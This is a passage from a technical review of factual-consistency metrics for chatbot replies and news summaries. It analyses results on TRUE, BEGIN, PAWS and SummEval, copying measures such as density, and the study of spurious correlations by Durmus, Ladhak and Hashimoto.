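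BERTScore and BARTScore did no better than token F1 on dialogue, so replacing word overlap with either one because of its nine-dataset average would not have helped on these replies. FactCC, trained on altered news summaries, was barely better than chance on DialFact.

Q² and SummaC did beat token F1, by about 7 and 6 points. SummaC's advantage over the large NLI model may come from splitting the text. SummaC and the NLI model were nearly equal on BEGIN, where annotators judged each sentence separately, and SummaC was well ahead on the other two datasets. But SummaC also used a different classifier, trained on VitaminC. Gupta and colleagues had found such training useful on DialFact, so the comparison cannot show whether the advantage came from the splitting or the classifier.

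DialFact may also understate how well entailment models perform, because Gupta and colleagues built part of it from replies that were difficult for existing classifiers. The classifier that Steen and colleagues adapted to chat scored well above Q² on both DialFact and the Q² replies, so the large NLI model's result is far from an upper limit.

### Why word overlap did well on BEGIN

BEGIN is the only dataset where word overlap beat entailment. Token F1 scored 86.4 and BERTScore 87.9, compared with 82.6 for the large NLI model and 79.7 for Q². *TRUE* attributes this to how much the consistent and inconsistent texts differ in overlap.

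| Dataset | Mean token F1, consistent | Mean token F1, inconsistent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 0.553 | 0.207 | 0.346 |
| DialFact | 0.394 | 0.249 | 0.144 |
| Q² replies | 0.368 | 0.264 | 0.104 |
| PAWS | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.003 |

The labels help explain why the difference is so large. The team used the first release of BEGIN, which Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues built from replies by GPT-2 and T5 (*Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*, 2021). A later release has 12,000 replies from more chatbots. In the 836 examples behind the main results, annotators classed 33.6 percent of replies as entailed, 32.2 percent as hallucinations, 27.5 percent as generic, 6.1 percent as off-topic and 0.6 percent as contradictions.

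*TRUE* labels every reply except the entailed ones as inconsistent, so half of the inconsistent examples are generic or off-topic. One generic reply, to a source that defines a ski, is "It seems you might like skiing in the winter." An off-topic reply to a message about Toyota describes the invention of rayon. Such replies share few words with their sources, so a word-overlap metric can reject them without detecting a factual error. The entailed replies can be near copies of their sources, such as one that repeats Elvis Presley's dates of birth and death.

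The examples contained almost none of the errors that word counts miss. Only about five of the 836 were direct contradictions, such as "Most law schools only offer a 10 year program" where the source has three years. The result therefore shows that word overlap can be used to detect whether a chatbot used its source at all, but provides little evidence about whether it can be used to detect when the chatbot got the source wrong.

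Shared words can also mislead entailment classifiers. Given a source saying that early skiers "used one long pole or spear", one chatbot replied that they were the first to do so. Dziri and colleagues tried three BERT classifiers on this reply, and all three wrongly labelled it as entailed. The researchers attributed the error to the high word overlap between the reply and the source.

BERTScore's lead over the entailment-based metrics is also modest. On BEGIN's larger test set, BERTScore scored 86.0, SummaC 84.2 and the large NLI model 82.8, while BLEURT fell to 82.2. The annotators' agreement was low to moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.41, where 1 is perfect), so differences of two or three points could depend on who did the labelling.

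### PAWS: when overlap carries no information

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the *PAWS* dataset so that word overlap would not reveal whether two sentences mean the same thing. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but differ in meaning. To make such pairs, a program tagged the words and names in a sentence by type, then refilled each slot with a word or name of the same type from that sentence. It kept the new sentence only if a language model assigned it nearly as high a probability as the original. Five people then judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing.

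Swapping mostly changes the meaning, so the researchers used a second method to get enough paraphrases. They translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back and kept results that used nearly the same words. Of the swapped Wikipedia pairs, 12 percent were paraphrases, compared with 94.9 percent of the translated pairs.

On the Wikipedia pairs, token F1 had a ROC AUC of 51.1 percent, almost exactly chance. Q² reached 89.7, SummaC 88.2 and the large NLI model 86.4, so these metrics can detect changes in meaning even when the words stay the same. This is the clearest evidence in *TRUE* for the critics of word counting, although the pairs are artificial and few chatbots make half their errors by swapping names.

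ROUGE-L also did well on these pairs, scoring 82.2 to BERTScore's 77.5. This is probably due to how the dataset was made rather than a general strength of overlap metrics that take account of order. Most non-paraphrases came from swapping words, which changes their order, and most paraphrases came from translation, which changes it less. A metric can therefore separate the two by measuring how far the order has changed.

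A test in the BERTScore paper supports this explanation. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues used the part of PAWS drawn from Quora questions, where both the paraphrases and the non-paraphrases were made by swapping. ROUGE-L fell to 53.6 percent and BLEU to 52.7, while BERTScore reached about 69. BERTScore is therefore somewhat sensitive to meaning even where word counts barely help, but it still put the wrong pair first nearly a third of the time.

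### Model size and source length

The best metrics in the comparison were also among the largest. Replacing the 11-billion-parameter NLI model with T5-Large, a much smaller version, lowered the nine-dataset average from 81.5 to 76.8 and cut its lead over the three learned similarity metrics from about 10 points to about 5. Smaller versions of BLEURT and BERTScore lost 3.7 and 1.3 points. SummaC reached 81.4 without an 11-billion-parameter model, so size does not fully explain the results.

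Q², SummaC and the large NLI model all did worse on sources of more than 200 tokens, even though SummaC's developers designed it for long documents. The ROC AUC of Q² and the large NLI model still stayed above 82.5 percent on sources of more than 500 tokens. TRUE pooled all the datasets except VitaminC for this test, and the longest sources come from the summary datasets, so the decline may partly reflect the change of task. No dialogue source in the comparison exceeds 174 tokens, so the metrics remain untested on chatbots that answer from long documents.

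### Errors of the metrics and errors in the labels

TRUE examined 80 examples where Q², SummaC and the large NLI model all disagreed with the human label, and found that the label was wrong in 35 of them. Labels were also wrong in 27 of 100 examples where one or two of the three disagreed with the label, compared with 10 of 100 examples chosen at random. Some apparent failures were therefore correct judgements, and the best metrics are probably a little more accurate than reported. Label errors also limit how much better a new metric could appear to be.

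Of the 180 hard examples, 21 contained a subtle inconsistency. In one example, "philately" is, according to the source text, the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin. A chatbot called it "actually a french word", and all three metrics got the example wrong. Averaging can hide such errors when the rest of the text is correct. In SummaC's example above, the mean of 0.67 might pass a filter, but the minimum of 0.04 would not. Using the minimum would catch more errors but also reject more good replies, because a single classifier mistake would be enough to reject a reply.

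Personal statements caused problems in 10 of the 62 dialogue replies the team examined. One reply correctly repeated that therapy and gradual exercise could help in some cases, then added "so I'm going to try that for now". SummaC and the large NLI model marked it inconsistent, probably because of the added clause. The team suggests removing such remarks before scoring, although that would conflict with the stricter BEGIN labels.

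### Combining metrics

TRUE also averaged the scores of Q², SummaC and the large NLI model for each text. This ensemble reached 86.0 on the nine datasets, 4.5 points above the best single metric. Most of the benefit came from two correct metrics outweighing a wrong one, which accounted for 85 percent of the cases where the ensemble was right and at least one metric was wrong.

The results for pairs of metrics show which combination matters. On the three dialogue datasets, the means of the published scores are as follows.

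| Combination | Dialogue mean |
|---|---|
| SummaC alone | 81.2 |
| Large NLI model and SummaC | 81.2 |
| Large NLI model and Q² | 86.0 |
| SummaC and Q² | 86.6 |
| All three | 86.5 |

Combining the two entailment methods did not improve scores on dialogue, presumably because they make similar mistakes. Combining either one with the question-based Q² gained about 4 points over Q² alone. A developer could therefore leave out the large NLI model without lowering scores on these datasets. On BEGIN, even the full ensemble (86.2) did no better than token F1.

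Later attempts show that combining metrics can also fail. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding what several variables have in common, to merge five scores: BERTScore against the source, Q², FaithCritic, a consistency score from the evaluation suite UniEval, and the verdict of a GPT-4o mini judge.

They tested the combined score on the later BEGIN data, without the generic replies, and on HaluEval, which includes hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote on request. On the Wizard of Wikipedia part of BEGIN, it separated the two labels well, with an area under the precision-recall curve (another summary across cut-offs) of 0.96. On the CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat parts, the area was only 0.65. With the cut-off the researchers chose, the score flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 CMU-DoG replies and all but one of the 3,805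 Topical-Chat replies as inconsistent. Its F1 there, averaged over both labels and weighted by their frequency, was still about 0.75 because most of the replies were inconsistent.

Across the five test sets, the combined metric had an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the GPT-4 judge alone. Combining metrics probably didn't help here because one of them, UniEval's consistency score, was at about chance on average in this test, whereas the three metrics in *TRUE*'s ensemble were each fairly accurate. Factor analysis also gives more weight to metrics that agree with each other, and they can agree because they share a bias.

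Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, instead learned each metric's weight from human judgements. Their method, an Explainable Boosting Machine, builds a score from many small decision trees and shows how much each input contributes. The inputs were judge models, word overlap, BERTScore, exact matching and comparisons of graphs representing each text's meaning. The table gives correlations with human ratings of answers and summaries generated by a Llama 3.1 model.

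| Task | Best single metric | Fused metric | Weight of overlap metrics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 | 29.8 |
| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 | 17.2 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 | 29.5 |
| Summaries of a conversation | 0.578 | 0.581 | 11.4 |

Only the gain on long answers is large. Word overlap kept a substantial weight in three of the four tasks, which suggests that it still adds information when a judge model is available. But the evidence is thin, with 100 human judgements per task. The figures for the fused metric come from a held-out part of those judgements, while the figures for single metrics appear to cover them all. Most of the inputs compare an answer with a reference answer, so the weights may not carry over to a chatbot whose replies must be checked against a source text.

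## The BEGIN benchmark: results on copied and on paraphrased replies

Word-overlap metrics did well on the first release of BEGIN because its supported replies shared far more words with their sources than its unsupported replies did. A harder test needs supported replies that paraphrase their sources and unsupported replies that copy from them. Dziri and colleagues released such a test in September 2022 as the final version of the benchmark, which covers more chatbots and includes an analysis that separates copying from support.

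### Replies and labels

The final version of BEGIN has 12,288 replies, up from 8,113 in the early release. Dziri and colleagues trained four systems on each of three corpora (Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat) and took at least 1,000 replies from each combination. Two of the systems, GPT-2 and T5, are plain language models. DoHA, which is built on BART, processes the source and the conversation separately. CTRL-Dialog is a version of T5 with extra input tokens that steer it towards less subjective, better supported replies. Each system received a source text and, from the conversation, only the previous message.

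Annotators chose one of three labels for each reply.

| Label | Share of replies (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | 23.5 | A rapper grew up in Compton and began a musical career as a teenager, as the source states |
| Not attributable | 70.1 | Ringo Starr created Pokémon, although the source only has Starr narrating *Thomas the Tank Engine* |
| Generic | 6.4 | "What else do you know about Zuckerberg?" |

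A reply is "not attributable" if any of its information lacks support, even if the rest is correct. The early release had separate labels for hallucinations, contradictions and off-topic replies. The final version merges them because a pilot study showed that the boundaries between them were hard to define.

Dziri and colleagues had three people label each reply, used the majority label, and left out replies on which all three disagreed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.7, compared with about 0.41 for the early release, whose annotators had answered a longer series of questions on five-point scales. The new labels are therefore more reliable, partly because the task was simpler.

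CTRL-Dialog gave unsupported replies 30.8 percent of the time. If the four systems contributed equal numbers of replies, the other three must have averaged about 83 percent. These chatbots are poor by current standards, but they make plenty of errors that can be used to test a metric.

### Measuring how much a reply copies

To separate copying from support, Dziri and colleagues used density, a measure that Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, had developed to describe how news summaries reuse the wording of articles. A program reads the reply from left to right. At each word, it looks for the longest sequence starting there that also occurs, unbroken, in the source. It records that sequence as a fragment and continues after it. If the reply r has |r| words and its fragments f have lengths |f|, then:

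Density = (1/|r|) × Σ |f|²

Suppose a ten-word text has two copied fragments, one of three words and one of four. Its density is (9 + 16)/10, or 2.5. If the same seven words were scattered singly through the text, its density would be 0.7. Because the fragment lengths are squared, each copied word adds the length of its fragment to the sum, so long copied passages raise the score more than scattered shared words do.

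The four replies about French cuisine have these densities:

| Reply | Supported | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source with "not" inserted | No | 5.08 |
| Correct sentence in the active voice | Yes | 2.33 |
| Reversal of who influenced whom | No | 1.70 |
| Paraphrase about what the French ate | Yes | 0.15 |

Density measures only wording, so both supported and unsupported replies can have a high or low density. The reversal breaks the source into short pieces, so it has a lower density than the correct active sentence. Unsupported replies with a high density are more likely to be long copies of the source with a word or phrase changed.

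Density also depends on the length of the reply. A ten-word reply copied whole has a density of 10, and a twenty-word one has a density of 20. High-density replies therefore tend to be longer.

### Copied errors and supported paraphrases

Dziri and colleagues divided the replies into low-, medium- and high-density bands and compared each metric's scores for the three labels within each band. They tested three overlap metrics (BLEU, ROUGE-L and token F1), three learned similarity metrics (BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT) and Q², all computed between the reply and its source.

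Over the whole test set, every metric had a higher median for supported replies than for unsupported ones. But under all seven metrics, unsupported replies with a high density scored higher on average than supported replies with a low density. A developer who used any of these scores to choose between a copied passage containing an error and an accurate paraphrase would usually choose the copied passage.

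The gap between supported and unsupported replies was also smaller at low density, where only Q² still clearly separated the two. This is consistent with the first result because the two comparisons involve different pairs of groups. The invented scores below illustrate this, with metric A behaving like word overlap and metric B like Q².

| Average score (invented) | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
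| Supported, high density | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Unsupported, high density | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Supported, low density | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Unsupported, low density | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Both metrics score copied errors higher than supported paraphrases, so no single cut-off on either metric would accept the typical paraphrase and reject the typical copied error. A developer could still use B by measuring density first and setting a cut-off of about 0.3 for low-density replies and 0.7 for high-density ones, because B's scores for supported and unsupported low-density replies differ by 0.30. Separate cut-offs would not help A identify supported paraphrases, because its scores for the two groups differ by only 0.02, which is too small a gap given the variation between individual replies.

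This pattern fits how Q² works, since the source usually contains no answer to questions generated from an invented phrase but does contain answers to some of those generated from a sound paraphrase.

A test on a mix of copied and paraphrased replies can hide the problem. Using the invented scores, suppose 90 percent of supported replies have a high density and 90 percent of unsupported ones have a low density. Metric A then averages 0.64 on supported replies and 0.14 on unsupported ones, so it appears to separate them very well. If a new chatbot paraphrases more, most of that gap disappears. Dziri and colleagues call the link between overlap and support a spurious correlation, meaning that overlap tracks the human labels only as long as supported replies happen to copy.

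Part of the result follows from the design of Q². A reply that copies fifteen words correctly and adds one false detail is "not attributable", but most of its content is supported. Q² averages over questions, so it is meant to give such a reply a fairly high score. This averaging does not explain the low scores of supported paraphrases, which a good metric would score near the top because everything in them is supported.

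Source length could also account for some of the low-density penalty, since scores were lower on the two corpora with long sources. This would be the case if replies from those corpora also copy less. Dziri and colleagues analysed density and corpus separately and published the scores as plots rather than averages, so the size of each effect is uncertain. All the chatbots and metrics they tested date from 2022 or earlier, so their results do not show whether newer evaluators share the bias.

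### A training set made for BEGIN

BEGIN has no training portion, because Dziri and colleagues did not want classifiers to learn its peculiarities. They instead built a separate set of about 8,000 examples from Wizard of Wikipedia and called it BEGIN-Adversarial.

The supported examples are human replies that contain no first-person pronouns and share at least 25 percent of their words with the source. This filter removes many opinions and anecdotes but, like AugWoW's overlap threshold, it probably also removes some good paraphrases.

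For most of the unsupported examples, Dziri and colleagues altered the source and had GPT-2 write a reply from the altered version. They swapped the subject and object, replaced up to two verbs, or replaced up to two names with others of the same type. The reply usually misstates the original source. Swapping the subject and object in the sentence about French cuisine would produce the same reversal that dodecaDialogue made, a kind of error that the Conv-FEVER training data did not target. Other examples are human replies that a program changed by negating them or replacing an adjective with its opposite. The rest are human replies based on a different passage, taken from conversations that began with the same topic so that a change of subject would not reveal that they were unsupported.

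GPT-2 also produced the generic examples. Its temperature was set low, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often and so leads to bland replies.

### How the classifiers did

Dziri and colleagues trained two models, T5-base and RoBERTa-large, on this set and on three older ones. They report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the classifier's uses of a label that are correct, and recall, the share of replies with that label that the classifier identifies. Because the average is unweighted, the rare generic replies count as much as the unsupported ones.

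| Training data | T5 macro-F1 (%) | RoBERTa macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| Dialogue NLI | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| AugWoW | 37.8 | 29.7 |
| BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| MNLI, then BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.3 | 45.2 |

A program that labelled every reply "not attributable" would have a macro-F1 of about 27.5 percent, given the label shares above. The two Dialogue NLI classifiers scored lower. The best classifier scored just under 46 percent, while human annotators had a precision of 96.4 percent. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the human figure is a precision rather than an F1 and was measured against a majority vote that included the annotators' own labels.

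The classifiers' errors also varied with density. With RoBERTa, F1 on supported replies was much higher for copied replies than for paraphrased ones, while F1 on unsupported replies was usually lower for copied ones. Dziri and colleagues infer that a classifier is very likely to label an unsupported reply as supported when overlap is high.

These figures are weaker evidence than the metric scores, because the F1 for a label rises when the label becomes more common. For example, a classifier might correctly label 80 percent of supported replies and 80 percent of unsupported ones at every density. If 10 percent of low-density replies are supported, its F1 on supported replies is 44 percent. If 60 percent of high-density replies are supported, that F1 rises to 83 percent, and its F1 on unsupported replies falls from 88 to 76 percent. The reported scores follow the same pattern, which can therefore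 arise without any bias towards copying. Balanced accuracy within each density band would have avoided the problem.

### Was it fair to treat "neutral" as "generic"?

To score the NLI classifiers, Dziri and colleagues mapped entailment to BEGIN's "fully attributable" label, contradiction to "not attributable" and neutral to "generic". The last mapping is hard to defend, because a neutral sentence can convey a lot of information that the premise neither supports nor rules out, while a generic reply conveys none.

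The instructions for writing NLI data show the difference. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced SNLI, asked workers for a caption that might be true of a photo. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answer was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The first caption does not support the specific details of the puppies and the stick, so a reply like that would be "not attributable" in BEGIN. According to *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023), workers on MNLI received the same "might be correct" definition of neutral.

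In their early release, Dziri and colleagues classed hallucinations and off-topic replies as kinds of neutral. Contradictions made up only about 1.5 percent of the unsupported replies in its development set. If the same share holds in the final version, an NLI classifier that makes no mistakes would label the other 98.5 percent of unsupported replies neutral, and the translation would turn them into "generic". Its F1 would be 100 percent on supported replies, about 16 on generic ones and 3 on unsupported ones, for a macro-F1 of about 40. With 10 percent contradictions, it would still reach only 45. The MNLI classifiers scored 34.6 and 36.4, not far below what a perfect NLI classifier could achieve under these rules.

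AugWoW was at a similar disadvantage. Many of the "not enough information" examples that Gupta and colleagues made for it contain many unsupported claims, but translating its labels into BEGIN's categories turns these into training examples for "generic".

The comparison in the table therefore exaggerates the advantage of BEGIN-Adversarial, the only training set with real generic examples. It would have been fairer to count neutral and contradiction together as unsupported and test the detection of generic replies separately. But the translation cannot explain why the classifiers trained on BEGIN-Adversarial also did so badly.

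A later experiment suggests that the three-way task is difficult for other reasons too. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite the chatbots' replies from BEGIN's development set into supported, unsupported and generic versions. T5 trained on these versions had a macro-F1 of 47.3 percent on the test set, barely above the 45.9 for BEGIN-Adversarial, even though its training data came from the same chatbots as the test replies. GPT-4, given a description of the three labels but no training examples, scored only 32.3. When Zhang and colleagues merged the generic and unsupported labels, GPT-4 scored 54.3, against 45.5 for random guessing.

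### Generic replies as a scoring problem

Of the three labels, supported replies are best, and generic ones, such as an admission of ignorance, are usually better than unsupported ones, which invent facts. The overlap and similarity metrics reversed the order of the last two, giving generic replies a lower median score than unsupported ones. Q² scored these two groups too similarly to distinguish them.

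Overlap metrics score generic replies below false ones because a generic reply shares few words with its source, while a false statement about a film still repeats the film's title and its characters' names. A developer who has a chatbot write several candidate replies and keeps the highest-scoring one would therefore tend to choose a false statement over an honest but generic reply.

It is less clear what score a generic reply should get. If a reply counts as consistent when the source supports every claim in it, a reply with no claims passes automatically, and a chatbot could get perfect scores by never giving any information. If generic replies fail, as they do under the two-label scheme in *TRUE*, a greeting gets the same label as a reply with a false date. Either way, a single number has to represent both how much a reply tells the user and whether the source supports it. Checking for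 generic replies separately, before running the consistency metric, avoids having to choose between these options.

### Short and long sources

Every metric gave higher scores to replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, where sources average 27 words, than to replies with the same label from CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, where they average 215 and 271 words. In the two corpora with long sources, supported and unsupported replies scored nearly the same. A cut-off chosen on Wizard of Wikipedia would reject most supported replies from the other two, and lowering it would mean accepting the unsupported ones as well.

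Part of the decline in token F1 follows from its formula, which lowers the score of a short reply for leaving out most of a long source. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Q² scores also fell, and Q² does not require a reply to cover its source.

The classifiers also had lower F1 scores on the corpora with long sources. RoBERTa trained on MNLI scored 10 points lower on supported replies in Topical-Chat than in Wizard of Wikipedia. However, supported replies are much rarer in Topical-Chat, which alone could explain a drop of that size.

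Kulkarni and colleagues tested their combined metric on BEGIN and also scored its components separately on each corpus. The table gives the same frequency-weighted F1 for three of the components.

| Metric | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithCritic | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| BERTScore with the source | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

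With the cut-offs chosen for it, BERTScore rejected all but five of the 10,356 replies, so its row is effectively a baseline for rejecting everything. FaithCritic and the judge did far better than this baseline on Wizard of Wikipedia, the source of FaithCritic's training data. Neither beat it on Topical-Chat, where FaithCritic rejected 97 percent of the replies and the judge was too lenient, flagging 1,993 when annotators had found roughly 3,100 unsupported. The judge clearly beat the baseline on CMU-DoG, although the sources there are eight times as long as in Wizard of Wikipedia.

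Length may therefore not be the main cause. The corpora also differ in subject and style, and a Topical-Chat source mixes news, encyclopedia text and unrelated fun facts. In *TRUE*, Q² and an entailment classifier performed well on much longer sources, but those were mostly news articles, and the models were far larger than the ones Dziri and colleagues trained. Researchers could isolate the effect of length by adding irrelevant sentences to short sources and measuring how far the scores for the same replies fall.

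## Learned metrics that track copying: the study by Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto

On BEGIN, all seven metrics scored copied errors above supported paraphrases on average. This suggests that trained metrics in general may agree with human labels largely because supported text is often copied. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) examined this possibility in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* by comparing trained metrics with simple measures of copying on chatbot replies and news summaries.

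### What makes a correlate spurious

Suppose researchers test a metric of reply quality on a set where professional writers wrote some of the replies and the rest are ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker's scores would match the human ratings almost perfectly, but they would not help separate good replies from bad ones in a set where both were equally grammatical.

Durmus and colleagues turn this example into a definition. Write H for the human score of a text, F for the metric's score, and S for some simpler attribute, such as grammaticality or word overlap. S is a spurious correlate if it correlates with H on the usual test data but not on a test set that researchers have carefully built to separate the two. F is spuriously correlated with S if two conditions hold:

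1. F and H correlate highly on the usual data but not on the separating set.
2. F still correlates with S on the separating set.

The definition therefore requires a second test set. A high correlation between F and S on the usual data satisfies neither condition.

The attribute of interest here is copying, which the study measures by density and coverage. Both come from Grusky and colleagues and use the same copied fragments, but coverage does not square their lengths:

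Coverage = (1/|r|) × Σ |f|

Coverage is the share of a reply's words that occur in the source. It differs from K-Precision only when a reply uses a word more times than the source does. The reversed reply about French cuisine has a coverage of 0.90, the correct active sentence 1.00 and the paraphrase 0.15. Grusky and colleagues warned that a text with high coverage can still express ideas that aren't in the source if it reorders the words, as the reversed reply does.

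### Copying measures against two metrics on dialogue

For dialogue, Durmus and colleagues used the human labels from the first release of BEGIN, which record whether a Wizard of Wikipedia source entails a chatbot's reply. They computed Spearman correlations for two trained metrics.

| Metric | Correlation with density | Correlation with coverage | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
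| MNLI+Adv | 0.514 | 0.451 | 0.373 |
| USL-H | 0.515 | 0.467 | 0.298 |

Both metrics correlated more strongly with copying than with the human labels. Coverage and density, which measure copying, also correlated with those labels significantly better than either metric did.

USL-H is a weak example because it does not measure consistency. *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Phy, Zhao and Aizawa, 2020) introduced it to score whether a reply is understandable, makes sense in context and has some further quality, such as being specific. One component was trained to distinguish real messages from ones with shuffled, missing or repeated words, and another to distinguish the real next message from a random one. Neither task requires checking facts. A sentence copied from Wikipedia is usually fluent and specific, which could explain much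 of USL-H's correlation with density.

The case against consistency metrics in dialogue therefore depends on MNLI+Adv, an entailment classifier that Dziri and colleagues trained on MNLI and then on altered Wizard of Wikipedia examples. With three labels, its BERT and T5 versions correctly classified only 68.5 and 69.3 percent of BEGIN's test replies, while individual annotators matched the majority label about 90 percent of the time. Its training may also have made it favour copying, because every supported example shared at least a quarter of its words with the source.

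The test data also favoured copying measures, because about half of the unsupported replies in this release are generic or off-topic. Dziri and colleagues found that their classifiers rarely confused such replies with entailed ones, but much more often confused entailed replies with hallucinations. Telling entailed replies from hallucinations is harder and matters most for consistency, and Durmus and colleagues did not report how well density separates the two.

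They found a similar pattern for general reply quality, using length and perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the wording) as the simple attributes. On Topical-Chat, a combination of the two correlated with human ratings better than any of three trained metrics did. On PersonaChat, USL-H had a correlation of 0.496 with human ratings and 0.506 with length alone. Neither length nor perplexity depends on what the other speaker said, so if a metric matches human ratings no better than they do, its correlation with those ratings is not evidence that it can judge a reply in context.

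### Ranking systems that write news summaries

The rest of the study is about news summaries, for which human ratings of many systems were available. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate the consistency of summaries from 1 to 5. Sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

Durmus and colleagues compared these ratings with scores from FactCC and from DAE, a classifier that checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. On single summaries, FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the expert ratings and 0.59 with density. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density correlated with the expert ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC did.

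They then checked whether each measure ranked the more consistent system first in every pair. They repeated the test on the systems they call "abstractive faithful", which have an average rating above 4.5 and a density below 30.

| Measure | All pairs ranked correctly (%) | Pairs within the group ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
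| Coverage | 56.5 | 26.6 |

On all pairs, a trained classifier did no better than density, which measures copied fragments. Fabbri and colleagues had already found that density ranked the systems much as the experts did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.65, meaning that the two rankings agreed on the order of about 82 percent of pairs. They suggested that overlap measures did well on consistency because most of the systems did little rewording.

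The drop within the group is harder to interpret. By Fabbri and colleagues' published averages, the group contains eight systems, which make only 28 pairs, so 38 percent is about three pairs below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The exact figures may also depend on details of the calculation. With those published averages, and one version of the system Pegasus, density ranks 16 of the 28 pairs correctly, or 57 percent. The eight systems also don't paraphrase heavily. Their densities run from 10 to 27, and a density of 27 means that the average word belongs to a copied passage 27 words long.

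The group's ratings also lie close together, between 4.65 and 4.95, which makes ranking difficult for any metric. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured this effect for metrics that compare a summary with a human-written one. When two systems differed by less than 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, the metric's order had almost no correlation with the human order. New papers typically report improvements of about that size. BERTScore and a question-based metric also did much worse on close pairs. They also found that human rankings shift when the sample of articles changes. FactCC and DAE could therefore have failed within the group because the systems were so similar, whether or not the metrics relied on copying.

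### Training a classifier to discard density

Durmus and colleagues next tried to remove the dependence on copying. They started from FactCC's synthetic training data and a language model called Electra, and trained the classifier as follows:

1. Electra encodes the article and summary as a list of numbers, the internal representation.
2. One output uses this representation to predict whether the summary is consistent.
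3. A second output uses the same representation to predict the summary's density.
4. Training calculates a gradient for each output, which gives the change in the model's parameters that would most reduce that output's error.
5. The density output learns from its gradient in the normal way. Before that gradient reaches the encoder, the program reverses its sign, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes density harder to predict.

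If θ stands for the encoder's parameters and η for the size of each step, the update is:

θ ← θ − η × (gradient of consistency error − λ × gradient of density error)

The weight λ starts at 0 and rises gradually to 1, so the encoder first learns the main task. By the end of training, it should keep information that helps predict consistency and lose information that reveals density.

FactCC's data could lead a classifier to learn density. If a program swaps one name in the middle of a copied 20-word sentence, the copied text splits into fragments of 10 and 9 words, and the density falls from 20 to about 9. A classifier could therefore catch many synthetic errors by detecting breaks in the copying, but it would then also penalise accurate paraphrases.

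The correlation with density fell to 0.28. Within the paraphrasing group, the new classifier ranked 59.2 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 37.9 percent for DAE, a gain of about six pairs out of 28. The fairest comparison is with the same Electra classifier trained without the density output, which ranked only 27.7 percent correctly. Adding that output raised accuracy over all pairs from 77.9 to 85.3 percent, or by about nine pairs out of 120. Nearly all of those nine were in the paraphrasing group, where the output was meant to help, and accuracy elsewhere barely changed. Even so, 59.2 percent is not far above guessing.

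Durmus and colleagues did not train or test such a classifier on chatbot replies, so we don't know whether the method would work for dialogue. They also did not report how well the new classifier's scores for single summaries agreed with the experts' judgments, which leaves its value as a filter unknown even for news. Removing density could also do harm if a chatbot's supported replies are mostly copies, because copying would then be a useful signal that the classifier ignores.

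### Does correlation with density prove reliance on it?

A perfect metric would also correlate with density on these data, because copied text is more often consistent. A metric's correlation with density is therefore evidence that the metric relies on density only if it is higher than the link between copying and consistency can explain.

If a metric and density were related only because both correlate with the human labels, their correlation would be about the product of their correlations with the labels. For MNLI+Adv, that product could not exceed 0.373. It would be 0.19 if density correlated with the labels at 0.5. We assume this figure because the study gives the real one only in a chart. The actual correlation between MNLI+Adv and density was 0.514, so they have something in common that the labels do not capture.

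That could be copying, but it could also be actual support that is missing from the noisy labels. Label noise lowers each score's correlation with the labels without changing the correlation between the two scores. The usual correction divides the product of the two label correlations by the reliability of the labels. Annotator agreement on this release was about 0.41, and using that as a rough measure of reliability raises the expected correlation from 0.19 to about 0.45, close to what Durmus and colleagues observed. The final labels are probably more reliable than 0.41, which would leave more of the observed correlation unexplained, but the dialogue result is still weak evidence of reliance on copying.

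The same calculation gives a clearer result for summaries. DAE and density each correlated with the experts' judgments at about 0.38, and the experts' agreement was 0.71, so the expected correlation between the two metrics is about 0.2. The actual correlation was 0.76. Noise cannot plausibly explain that difference, so DAE scores must depend on copying itself or on something that nearly always accompanies it.

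### Evidence that would separate the two readings

A direct test would change copying and support independently. Researchers could paraphrase supported replies, which reduces copying but leaves support intact. They could also swap two names in the original replies, which removes support but keeps most of the wording. If a metric relies on copying, its score would fall more after the paraphrase than after the swap, and the reverse would be true of a metric that measures support.

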